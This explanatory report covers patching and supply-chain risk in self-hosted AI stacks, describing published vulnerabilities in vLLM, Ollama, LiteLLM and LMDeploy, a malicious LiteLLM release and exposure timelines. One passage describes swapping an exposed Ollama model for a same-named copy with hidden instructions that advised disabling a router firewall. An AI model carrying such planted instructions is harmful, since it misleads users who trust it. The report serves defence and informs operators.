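# Security updates and supply-chain risk in self-hosted AI systems

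## What a self-hosted AI system is made of and how updates reach it

A self-hosted deployment is an AI system whose model and serving software run on machines the operator controls. Companies, universities and individuals build these systems from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, and from software, most of it free, that loads the model and handles requests. The operator keeps its data to itself and can stay on one version for as long as it likes. It is also responsible for installing updates. Staying on an old version leaves the system with flaws that attackers know about, but an update can break something that worked and occasionally contains code planted by an attacker.

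### The layers of one server

A company might run an open-weight model for its staff on a single server with several GPUs, the graphics processors that do the model's arithmetic. Employees use the model through a chat page in their browser. The system has eight layers of software, including the chat page.

The interface is Open WebUI, a web application that stores the accounts, the conversations and any documents people upload. It sends each question to an AI gateway, a program that routes requests to several models and holds the keys to them. The company has chosen LiteLLM as its gateway and registered two paid services alongside the local model for days when the server is full, so leaked keys would cost it money. The gateway passes requests for the local model to the inference server, which loads the model into GPU memory and computes the answers. The company uses vLLM for this. Luu (2026),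 in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports more than 5.6 million installs a month through Python's package installer and 2.5 million downloads of ready-made images.

vLLM leaves much of the mathematics to a machine-learning framework, PyTorch. Below PyTorch lie native libraries, compiled code for the particular hardware. They include NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit and FlashInfer, a collection of kernels, which here means small programs that run on the GPU. Then come the GPU driver, through which the operating system controls the card, and the container runtime, in this case Docker, which starts each program in an isolated environment with its own files. Linux is at the bottom. Even the low layers can affect the answers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a driver update can change a model's output while the model files stay exactly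 as they were.

The middle layers are hard to update separately. vLLM's developers compile many of its kernels in advance, and according to vLLM's *GPU* installation guide, these kernels are incompatible with other versions of CUDA and PyTorch, and sometimes even with the same PyTorch version built with different settings. In the forum thread *Hard dependency on Torch 2.9.0?*, a user with PyTorch 2.9.1 asked whether it was enough to edit vLLM's requirement, which named 2.9.0 exactly, and was told there was no guarantee it would work. A repaired PyTorch could therefore be available for weeks before an operator could use it, until vLLM's developers released a version built against it.

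In November 2026 vLLM (2026) announced a move to a stable binary interface, which lets operators install compatible PyTorch upgrades without rebuilding vLLM. FlashInfer's precompiled kernels still have to match the installed FlashInfer version, so operators must update them at every FlashInfer upgrade. One update can also change several layers at once. For example, vLLM's release notes for version 0.20.0 list a new default CUDA version and PyTorch 2.11, and classify the PyTorch upgrade as a breaking change.

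### What comes with the model

A model comes as a folder of files. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour, make up nearly all of its size. The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works with. The chat template arranges the turns of a conversation in the format used in training, and a configuration file holds settings such as the number of layers and the maximum input length. Some publishers add Python code that the inference server has to run to load the model, so downloading one of these models means downloading a program as well as data.

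These files differ in how much an operator can learn by looking at them. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts from trained ones. Anyone can compare two chat templates and see what changed, but two sets of weights may differ in billions of numbers, and inspecting those numbers doesn't show what the model will now do. A model's name is also an unreliable guide, because many operators run quantized copies, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that such copies behave differently from the original and often have the same name.

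The company also runs models it did not choose. The standard Open WebUI image includes a speech recognition model and an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and make document search possible. A slimmer image leaves both models out and, by default, downloads the main embedding model from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, when it first starts.

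### Four routes for an update

The company's three upper programs are all available as Python packages. A package lists its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, and usually gives a range of versions for each, such as 2.0 up to but not including 3.0. Python's installer, pip, looks up the available versions on PyPI, a public package registry, and normally chooses the newest one in the range. It then repeats this for that package's own dependencies until it has a complete set, and downloads and installs everything.

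The same command can therefore produce different software on different days. Luu describes vLLM tests that passed one day and crashed two days later, though vLLM's own code had not changed. After hours of searching, the developers traced the crashes to a new FlashInfer release that the build had picked up automatically. They have since switched to lock files, which record the exact version of every package, and the problem has mostly gone away. Upgrades can also leave old dependencies in place, because by default pip keeps an installed version that still fits the range. A company that upgrades Open WebUI may therefore still be running it on an old, flawed library.

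A server like this one more likely gets the three programs as container images. An image contains a program, its libraries and much of an operating system. The publisher uploads it to an image registry and attaches a tag, a readable name such as `latest` or `v1.86.2`. When an operator pulls an image by tag, Docker looks up which image the tag points to at that moment and downloads it. The running container keeps its old files until someone removes it and creates a new one. Open WebUI's update instructions include this step.

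Publishers can move tags. IBM's *Digests versus image tags* gives the example of `redis:3`, a tag for a widely used database, which pointed first to version 3.2.10 and later to 3.2.11. A digest cannot move, because it is a hash of the image's content: Docker's *Image digests* explains that even a small change to the content produces a completely different digest. The distinction matters in practice because one project may offer half a dozen kinds of reference at once. For Open WebUI they are these:

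| Reference | What it points to | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `:main` or `:latest` | The newest build of the main development branch | With every change to that branch |
| `:dev` | The newest pre-release build | With every change to that branch |
| `:X.Y` | The newest patch release of one minor version | With each patch release |
| `:vX.Y.Z` | One stable release | Never, by the project's policy |
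| `:git-` and a commit ID | One exact state of the source code | Never, by the project's policy |
| `@sha256:` and a digest | One exact image | Cannot change |

"By the project's policy" is a weaker assurance than "cannot", since it depends on the publisher keeping its promise and keeping control of its account. The same tag can also mean different things in different projects. Open WebUI's *Docker images and tags* warns that `latest` does not mean the newest stable release, but for LiteLLM it does, according to *LiteLLM release versioning is changing* (Jiang, 2026). If the company used `latest` for both in one settings file, it could get a development build of Open WebUI and a stable release of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* advises against using `latest` in production and recommends a digest or a full version number instead.

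Since version 1.84.0, LiteLLM has raised the middle number of its version with each weekly release and the last number only for an urgent fix. Jiang's scheme therefore lets an operator see that 1.84.1 repairs something in 1.84.0. An operator who has pinned a digest gets neither kind of release until someone changes the digest by hand.

Model files are updated differently. On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, and every change to its files creates a revision with its own ID. If the company gives its inference server only the model's name, the loading software looks up the newest revision at start-up and downloads any files that differ from the copy on disk. A publisher who corrects a chat template can therefore change how the server behaves after its next restart. The company can prevent this by specifying a revision ID. Update practices vary here too. For example, Open WebUI supplies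 a script that pulls the latest version of every model installed in Ollama, an inference server common on smaller machines.

Some programs handle their own updates or rely on a separate tool. Open WebUI has a button that checks for a newer release, though in a Docker installation an administrator still has to pull the image. Watchtower, a separate tool, automatically checks for new images at a set interval, downloads them and recreates the containers. The Open WebUI project suggests Watchtower for home use, but for critical systems it recommends a tool that only sends notifications. One reason is that a new version may reorganise the database when it first starts. Returning to the old image does not reverse that change, so the operator then needs a backup. The original Watchtower is no longer maintained and fails with Docker 29 and later, so anyone who relied on it has had to find a replacement.

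Updates to the three lowest layers (the GPU driver, the container runtime and Linux itself) mostly arrive through the Linux distribution's package manager, which can install them unattended. A new driver or kernel normally takes effect only after a reboot, which administrators tend to postpone on a server that people use all day.

### What a hosted provider would otherwise do

If the company bought access to the model through a hosted API, a service that answers requests over the internet, the provider would maintain the inference server and everything beneath it, and would choose the weights, tokenizer and template. The company would still be responsible for its chat interface, perhaps a gateway, the ordinary machine those run on, and its keys.

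A company that used a hosted model would lose control over when the model changes. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while its users could not return to the earlier version. A self-hosted model changes only if someone in the company changes it or leaves a moving reference in place. Likewise, every flaw in the software around the model remains until someone updates that software or a moving reference brings in a fix.

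### How much software this is

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the roles an AI system has to fill, from data collection and training to serving, and used a language model to help find candidates for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then pinned each project to a released version and resolved the dependencies with the native package managers of six ecosystems.

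The 48 projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, which in turn bring in 11,508 other packages, called transitive dependencies. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their dependencies another 309 million, so operators take on nearly four lines of dependency code for each line in the projects they chose.

The company's server has less software than this because it doesn't train models or collect training data. But the count leaves out GPU drivers and includes only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++. The native layer is written in those languages, so the study measured the part of the stack that vLLM depends on most least well. The figures are good evidence of the order of magnitude, but a poor estimate for any particular installation.

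*How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) illustrates this growth with a Java project that names eight packages. One of them, a starter kit for web applications, brings in 47 others, and the full tree contains 127. Arafat also measured 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems and divided each project's number of transitive dependencies by its number of direct ones. Results for five of the ten ecosystems are below.

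| Ecosystem | Direct (mean) | Transitive (mean) | Ratio (mean) | Ratio (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| Go Modules | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Maven (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.70 | 4.00 |

Arafat leads with the ratio of 24.7 for Maven and calls the pattern systematic. The median of 4 suggests that a minority of very large dependency trees accounts for much of that figure, although 28% of the Maven projects do exceed a ratio of ten. The PyPI row matters more for a server built mainly on Python, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Popular packages are often libraries with few dependencies, while an inference server or a chat application is a finished program that depends on many such libraries. The 48 projects in the reference stack declare close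 to a hundred packages each. A Python package can also contain compiled libraries that a count of package names misses.

The usual tools for maintaining software do not work on every part of a self-hosted AI system, which makes its size harder to manage. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four structural gaps. One is a lack of verifiability, because two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights. An outsider can rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare the hashes, but a model's hash can only be used to check that the file arrived intact, not how the publisher made it.

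The versioning gap arises when components depend on each other but no file records the dependency. For example, Open WebUI's document search depends on an index computed by a particular embedding model. If the company changes the embedding model but keeps the index, search can keep returning results of lower quality without any installer reporting an error. The gap is widest for customers of hosted APIs, who cannot keep a copy of the model they tested. Being able to keep that copy is an advantage of running the model in-house.

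Observability, the third property on the list, is difficult because AI systems tend to fail quietly. Their answers get worse while response times stay normal and no error appears. When several components changed in the same fortnight, nobody can easily tell which one caused the decline. Traceability fails because no software connects a dataset or a model to everything derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge collection of images used for training, and nobody could produce a list of the affected models.

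### Flaws, fixes and deliberate harm

Some of the thousands of packages on a machine will contain vulnerabilities, unintended flaws that an attacker can use. A publicly catalogued vulnerability has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Most entries also get a severity score from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The published score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would generally follow, but not whether the company's server uses the component or exposes it to the internet. A patch is the change that removes the flaw, and operators normally receive it in a new release. An exploit is a working method of attack, often a short program.

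The CVE catalogue is incomplete, so the absence of a CVE number is weak evidence that a component is secure. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) gathered 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub and found that such reports were growing far faster than CVE entries. Their total is rough because they used an automatic classifier to pick out most of the discussions and tested it on only 100 posts.

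Nguyen and colleagues define an AI security issue broadly, as "any adversarial or accidental conditions" that undermine a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An operator deciding how soon to install an update has to distinguish between the two, because they call for opposite responses. Updating removes an accidental flaw in the old version, and delay gives attackers more time to exploit it. But if the new version is a malicious release, one that contains deliberately harmful code, the operators who update fastest are exposed first. On 24 March 2026, two LiteLLM releases on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained code that stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, as Mozilla.ai recounts in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. A company that didn't update its gateway that week avoided the theft but kept any flaws in its older version.

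New versions can also introduce accidental faults. Luu reports that in May 2026 vLLM's developers had to issue two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0, because that version broke one model on certain multi-GPU machines and badly slowed another. Testing can catch such faults before staff notice them. A malicious release is harder to catch because its author wants the program to keep working normally. Scanners that compare installed versions with the CVE catalogue will miss it on the day it appears, because nobody has catalogued it yet.

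## Known flaws in inference servers and what an update repairs

An inference server takes in prompts, model files, images, web links and messages from other processes of the same program. Most of the vulnerabilities described here arise because the program acts on one of these inputs without checking it first. The repair adds the missing check or stops the program from accepting that kind of input. Four classes cover them:

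| Class | What the program fails to check | What an attacker can gain | What a fix changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | Whether incoming data contains instructions as well as values | The ability to run commands on the server | Developers switch to a format that holds only values, or verify the sender |
| Memory error in a file parser | Whether a file really has the size and structure it declares | Secrets from the server's memory, or control of the server | The parser compares the declared size with the real one before reading or writing |
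| Fetching of attacker-chosen addresses | Where a link in a request leads | Access to internal machines that only the server can reach | The server refuses internal addresses or allows only listed ones |
| Missing access check | Who sent the request | Use of whatever function lies open, from free answers to deleting models | The function requires a login or a key |

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in several servers

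Large models often run as several processes that send each other messages across GPUs or machines. The sender turns a Python object into bytes and the receiver rebuilds it, a step called deserialization. Python's own format, pickle, can include instructions that Python runs while rebuilding the object, so it is safe only if no outsider can send messages to the receiver. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications on language models, read pickled messages from a network connection without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could connect could run commands on the machine.

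The researchers then found almost the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied entire files between projects. SGLang's flawed file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers had borrowed from both. All these projects used a messaging library called ZeroMQ, and Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that November, the projects stood as follows:

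| Project | CVE number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON replaced pickle (October 2024) |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine, V1, replaced the flawed V0 as the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Each message must carry a code computed with a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | The msgpack format replaced pickle (June 2025) |
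| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (research software) | None | No fix |

These repairs differ in strength. Plain JSON holds only data, so reading a hostile message does not execute code. NVIDIA's secret key stops only attackers who do not have it. vLLM's new default protects only the installations that use it, so an operator who had deliberately chosen the old engine would have had to change that setting as well as update.

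The tools that operators use to find flaws also miss copied code. A package manager records that one program depends on another, but not that a developer pasted in part of its source, so a scanner would not have flagged SGLang based on vLLM's CVE entry. Severity scores can mislead too. The Hacker News lists two for the flaw in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3, so a company that treats only critical flaws as urgent might have hurried or waited depending on which score its scanner showed.

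Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable inference servers. Oligo reports only that some of the connections clearly belonged to such servers in production.

### Bleeding Llama: a model file that misstates its size

Ollama can load models from GGUF files, which list a model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its weights) and the dimensions of each. A user can upload a GGUF file and have Ollama quantize it. According to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the technical report by Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, Ollama used only the declared dimensions to calculate how many numbers to convert, and never checked the result against the amount of data in the file. If the file declared a million numbers but contained far fewer, Ollama kept reading into adjacent memory and wrote the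 contents into the new model file.

That memory can hold other users' prompts, the system prompts of other models, and environment variables, which often include API keys. An attacker could collect the result by using Ollama's model upload feature to send it to an outside server. None of this required a password. Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program when it reads beyond its data. The flaw was in the one place where Ollama used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses this protection.

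Version 0.17.1 checks that each tensor's declared position and size fit inside the file, according to MITRE's official catalogue record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). It checks the length again just before the conversion. The update stops further leaks but cannot undo earlier ones, so Cyera also advises replacing the keys and passwords of any server that was reachable from the internet.

Operators had little chance of learning that this update was urgent. Repo One's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a page from a US Department of Defense code repository, reproduces the release notes for 0.17.1. They list six changes, including support for a new model family, lower memory use and a setting that turns off automatic update downloads, but do not mention security. The notes for 0.17.4 later warned that 0.17.1 would not update itself and that its users had to download Ollama again. The Department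 of Defense project was still on 0.12.11 when someone proposed the change to 0.24.0.

The main dates, all in 2026, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Cyera reports the flaw to Ollama |
| 24 or 25 February | Ollama releases 0.17.1, which contains the fix |
| 26 February | Cyera warns Ollama that users will not see the urgency of a fix not marked as a security patch |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, for a number |
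| 28 April | Echo, a company authorised to issue CVE numbers, assigns one |
| 2 to 5 May | Cyera publishes its report and an advisory |
| 4 May | The CVE record becomes public |

Ollama had asked Cyera to arrange the CVE number. Cyera proposed publishing an advisory on GitHub as a faster route. When MITRE had still not resolved the request after eight weeks, Cyera turned to Echo.

Secondary accounts give other dates. trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* puts the release of 0.17.1 on 1 May, which makes the fix look simultaneous with the announcement. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama Exposes 300,000 AI Servers to Memory Leaks* moves the announcement to 10 May. Mondoo, a security company, dates the release to 24 February and NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates it to the 25th, but this difference is less important. Cyera's own timeline dates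 the CVE record to 1 May, three days before the date in the record itself, and includes an entry for 29 February 2026, a day that did not exist.

The fix was therefore public for nearly ten weeks before the catalogue listed the flaw. Ollama is open source, so anyone could read the changed code during that time and work out what it repaired. Mondoo points out that scanners that rely on the catalogue had nothing to report. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 4 May, although reading a server's memory in this way might leave few traces that an operator would notice.

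CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) added to the confusion by describing what looks like the same flaw under a second number, CVE-2026-5757. It credits Jeremy Brown, who found the flaw with the help of AI. The Center, which coordinates vulnerability reports between researchers and developers, tried to contact Ollama on 9 February but could not reach anyone. On 22 April, eight weeks after the release of 0.17.1, it announced that no patch was available, so an operator who relied on that note would have seen no reason to update.

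According to NewMaxx, nobody had publicly established by 10 May whether 0.17.1 repairs both entries. The two descriptions of the missing check match closely, but the Center's note mentions writing to memory, which the Bleeding Llama record does not, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* names only version 0.13.5 as affected. The two entries probably describe the same flaw, but an operator has no good reason to stop at 0.17.1 either way. By November 2026, Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* listed versions in the 0.40 series.

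Updating Ollama on Windows was itself a risk. CERT Polska (2026) reported that the routine meant to verify a downloaded update always returned success. Ollama for Windows installs updates silently, so an attacker who replaced the download could run any program. Version 0.17.1 did not fix this. Ollama's developers added a fix to the source code on 11 May, but Mondoo noted that they had not yet released it.

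### CVE-2026-22778: code execution through a video

The vLLM flaw combined two errors. When a client sent a broken image, vLLM returned the error message from PIL, the Python library that tried to open it, which contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who corrupts memory does not know which address to target. The leaked address reduced the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight, according to the official description in Debian's *CVE-2026-22778*.

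The other error was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also occur inside videos. A malformed video made the decoder write beyond the memory set aside for it. An attacker who had the leaked address could use this error to run commands on the server. The attacker only had to send a link to the video, because vLLM downloads it.

vLLM's developers had not written the faulty decoder. It belongs to FFmpeg, a widely used video toolkit, and vLLM received it inside OpenCV, an image-processing package with its own compiled copy. An operator who updated FFmpeg through the Linux package manager would have left that copy untouched, and a list of installed Python packages would have shown OpenCV but not FFmpeg. Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* gives the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, and only on servers with a video model. The example company would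 have been safe with a model that handles only text.

The entry for CVE-2026-22778 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) links to two code changes and to release 0.14.1. Removing the memory address from error messages makes the decoder flaw much harder to exploit, but a complete repair also requires fixing the decoder.

vLLM requires no API key by default, and the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), warns that the attack was feasible through one route even on servers that had one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user. A proxy in front of the server that required a login on every route would have kept out strangers, but not an employee with a valid login.

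OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* bases its title on more than 3 million downloads of vLLM a month. Downloads overstate the number of servers because automated builds and tests fetch the package again each time they run. Many installations also do not serve a video model, so the flaw does not affect them. The number of vulnerable servers was almost certainly far smaller than the title suggests, but nobody appears to have counted them.

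Downloading from a link supplied by a stranger is risky even if the decoder has no flaws. The request comes from the server, which may be able to reach databases, administration pages or a cloud provider's credential service that the stranger cannot. Exploiting this access is called server-side request forgery. To prevent it, a program has to work out where a link leads, refuse internal addresses, and check again after every redirect. Operators can add protection outside the program by limiting the connections the server may open. MITRE's record recommends such limits for Ollama servers that cannot yet be updated with the Bleeding Llama fix, because the limits would stop the server from uploading the stolen data.

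### When the newest version is still open

An update can repair a vulnerability, but it usually doesn't change a misconfiguration, which is a setting that exposes a program that otherwise works as its developers intended. Ollama servers can have both problems. Ollama's functions for creating and uploading models require no authentication. According to MITRE's record, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many operators change one documented setting so that other machines can connect. (Cyera, however, states that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default.) Version 0.17.1 repaired the memory leak, but it didn't close servers that operators had opened to the internet.

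Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, tested this with new installations. They recruited volunteers who had computer science degrees and knew nothing about the study. The volunteers followed online tutorials to install the latest versions of six platforms, and made the installations reachable from the internet. Ollama accepted requests without authentication to 11 of the 13 functions tested. Open WebUI did so for 3 of 19, and required a login before anyone could chat. Both programs were up to date, so the difference came from how their developers had designed access.

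Vulnerability databases do not consistently distinguish flaws from settings. In December 2025, Ollama's missing authentication received its own CVE number, CVE-2025-63389, with a critical rating. GitLab's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) links to a report from the same GitHub account that hosts Liu and colleagues' project page. NewMaxx, by contrast, treats the open interface as documented behaviour. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that software should require users to set a password before first use, because people who follow a tutorial tend to keep the defaults.

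The entry can still mislead an operator because databases disagree on which versions are affected. GitLab lists versions up to 0.12.3. OSV's *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg* (2025) lists 0.13.5 as the last affected version and gives no fixed one. A scanner that relies on either range could stop warning about newer versions, even though MITRE's record from May 2026 still describes the functions for creating and uploading models as unauthenticated.

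Default passwords fall between the two categories. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, came with a default database password that anyone could read in its source code. Liu and colleagues found 358 Dify servers whose database port was open to the internet, and 217 (61%) accepted that password. The developers chose a poor default, and the operators opened the port and kept the password. A new version that generated random passwords would protect new installations, but existing databases would normally keep the old password until someone changed it.

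### What internet scans have counted

Liu and colleagues also measured exposure across the internet with a tool called LENS. It takes addresses from FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, checks which ones respond, and sends requests to functions that each platform is known to offer. In August 2025 it covered 16 platforms and 71,249 listings. Of the targets that responded, 75% allowed interaction without authentication.

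That percentage applies to a much smaller group than the 71,249 listings. LENS removed dead and duplicate entries, which left about 25,000 targets. Roughly 13,500 of these answered its requests, and about 10,000, or one in seven of the original listings, let at least one request through without authentication.

Many of those 10,000 were probably working as intended. Open WebUI and Dify make up nine-tenths of them, and both normally require a login. LENS counts a target as exploitable if a single function returns valid content, and even a sign-in page qualifies. A chat application has to show its sign-in page and some settings to everyone. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test, looking for web interfaces that a stranger could enter without logging in:

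| Platform | Targets that answered | Open without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | 4,448 | 35 (0.8%) |
| SillyTavern | 2,120 | 34 (1.6%) |
| AnythingLLM | 238 | 48 (20.2%) |

They found no such access on Dify. For an operator of Open WebUI, 0.8% is a much better guide than 75%.

Of the 430 Ollama servers that answered, 417 would have let a stranger replace a model with one of the same name that carried hidden instructions. In a demonstration, a model altered in this way recommended an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption and told the user to switch off the router's firewall. Users would have had little reason to suspect the change because the model's name stayed the same.

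Published counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. Liu and colleagues cite three from 2025: a Cisco search that found about 1,100, a Censys count of 10,600, and an earlier academic study with 155,423 listings. Their own FOFA search returned 384,588. Cyera gave a figure of about 300,000 in May 2026 without explaining how it was obtained. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) repeats that figure as the number of servers Bleeding Llama likely affects.

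This is partly because these search engines list servers that have since gone offline. FOFA returns nearly a year of results by default, and a server whose address changes can appear more than once. When LENS tried 9,999 of the Ollama listings, only 1,959 responded, and removing duplicates left 1,811. If that sample was typical, the 384,588 listings represented about 70,000 live servers. Only 421 of the 1,811 accepted a request without authentication, which would mean about 16,000 across the full list. Both estimates are rough because the listings FOFA supplied may not have been a random sample.

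The studies' definitions also differ. The earlier academic study found that 80% of its sampled Ollama servers responded without authentication, compared with 23% for LENS. Liu and colleagues suggest their stricter criteria as one reason. For Open WebUI, however, the earlier study's figure was lower, at 0.5% compared with 71% in theirs. Stricter criteria cannot explain that difference, but counting sign-in pages and public settings might.

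Operators would learn more from a count of the versions in use, which LENS attempted. It compared the versions it could identify with 116 CVE entries and found that 22.5% of all targets matched at least one, as did 79% of the 100 targets it ranked most at risk. The true share of outdated servers was probably higher, because some servers do not reveal their version and LENS found CVE entries for only eight of the 16 platforms. However, a matching version does not show that an attacker could use the flaw. For example, a vLLM server would match CVE-2026-22778 whether or not it had a video model.

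LENS ran its scan six months before the fixes for Bleeding Llama and the vLLM video flaw, so it does not measure how quickly operators installed either. Cyera's figure of 300,000 does not measure this either, because it counts servers reachable from the internet, some of which had presumably installed 0.17.1 or a later version by May. A scan also cannot show that anyone has misused a server, since a server responds to a researcher's request the same way whether or not an attacker has already accessed it.

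Scans also miss every server on a private network. The example company's vLLM server should accept connections only from the gateway, so FOFA would not list it. But if the server ran a video model on an unpatched version of vLLM, an employee or someone using a stolen employee account might still be able to send it a harmful link through the chat page.

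## The time between a fix, an attack and an installation

Six dates matter for a security flaw: when a developer introduces it, when somebody finds it, when a fixed version comes out, when an advisory describes the flaw, when attackers first use it, and when a server's operator installs the fix. The operator controls only the last one, and the others do not always come in this order. Attackers sometimes use a flaw before the software's developers know about it, and a fix can be public for weeks before anyone explains what it repairs, as with Ollama's memory leak.

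The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw and a given deployment has not yet installed the fix. Nobody can date the moment when attackers became able to use a flaw, so the calculation starts from the first known attack:

exposure window = max(0, installation time − first-attack time)

If an operator installs the fix before the first attack, the window is zero. The fix counts as installed when the fixed version is running, not just downloaded.

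The result is a lower bound, because researchers learn only of attacks that reach their sensors or that victims report. It also does not show whether anyone attacked this particular server.

### CVE-2026-42208: a flaw over a weekend

LiteLLM keeps the keys it has issued in a database and looks up each caller's key there. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 copied whatever the caller sent as a key into the text of the database query. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key, an attack called SQL injection. The attacker didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the key check itself. Version 1.83.7 passes the key to the database as a separate value, which the database does not interpret as a command.

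The release dates below come from the package's version history, *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), by BerriAI, the company that develops LiteLLM. The security company Sysdig recorded the attack, and its director of threat research described it the next day in *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026). The last date comes from OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | BerriAI releases 1.81.16, the first version with the flaw |
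| 13 April | BerriAI releases 1.83.7, which contains the fix |
| Monday 20 April, 21:14 | An advisory appears on the security page of LiteLLM's own code repository |
| Friday 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub lists the advisory in its global database, which feeds many scanners |
| Sunday 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig observes the first attack |
| Friday 8 May, 03:38 | The CVE record becomes public |

The date of discovery is missing. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, write in *Security Update* that the report came through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The advisory credits Tencent YunDing Security Lab. The report must have arrived in the 46 days between the first two dates in the table.

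Suppose an operator's scanner raised the alarm on Friday afternoon and the operator installed the fix on Monday at 09:00. The exposure window was 28 hours and 36 minutes. Other habits would have led to very different results:

| What prompts the update | Fixed version running | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly update of everything, Mondays at 09:00 | 20 April, 09:00 | None, with almost six days to spare |
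| The repository advisory, acted on the next morning | 21 April, 09:00 | None, with almost five days to spare |
| The global listing, acted on the same evening | 24 April, 20:00 | None, with 32 hours to spare |
| The global listing, left until after the weekend | 27 April, 09:00 | 28 hours 36 minutes |
| The CVE record, acted on the same morning | 8 May, 09:00 | 12 days 4 hours 36 minutes |

An operator who kept up with releases would have been safe without reading any advisory. The fixed package was on PyPI 13 days before the attack, so even a one-week cooldown (a rule that delays installing new releases) would have left time to install it. The date is less certain for the stable container images, which BerriAI publishes only after a 12-hour load test. Dholakia and Jaffer say a stable release came before the advisory, so it came out on 20 April at the latest.

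The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.83.7-stable* highlight four new features and a set of interface tests. The warning above these highlights is about a change that could break monitoring dashboards, and it includes advice to review alerts before upgrading. Someone using these notes to decide whether the update was worth the trouble might well have postponed it.

Caution after the March credential theft could also leave a gateway vulnerable. An operator who froze it at 1.82.6, the last version before the malicious releases, still had the injection flaw, though installations last updated before 26 February did not.

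Clark reports that the attacker went straight for the three database tables holding the gateway's keys, the credentials for paid model services and the configuration secrets, and ignored the tables of users and teams. Sysdig saw no later use of stolen keys, so the attempted theft is not known to have succeeded. Clark still advises anyone whose vulnerable gateway was reachable from the internet to replace every key in it. Dholakia and Jaffer recommend only a review of the database's query history, and point out that the effect depends on how the operator has configured the system. Replacing the keys seems the better choice if strangers could reach the gateway, because one set of stolen provider credentials can cost more than an afternoon spent issuing new ones.

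Operators who could not update on Friday could instead change a single setting. According to the advisory, turning off the storage of error logs closed the route to the flawed query. Changing that setting in time ends the exposure window just as installing the fix does.

### CVE-2026-33626: an attack overnight

Days before the LiteLLM attack, Sysdig recorded a faster one on LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. LMDeploy accepts links to images, and before version 0.12.3 it fetched them without checking whether they led to internal machines. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), the advisory was listed globally at 15:04 on Tuesday 21 April, and the first attack came at 03:35 on Wednesday, 12 hours and 31 minutes later. The attacker spent eight minutes using the flaw to look for cloud credentials and internal services. An operator who read the advisory on Tuesday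 afternoon and installed the fix at 09:00 the next day would have been exposed for 5 hours and 25 minutes after the first attack.
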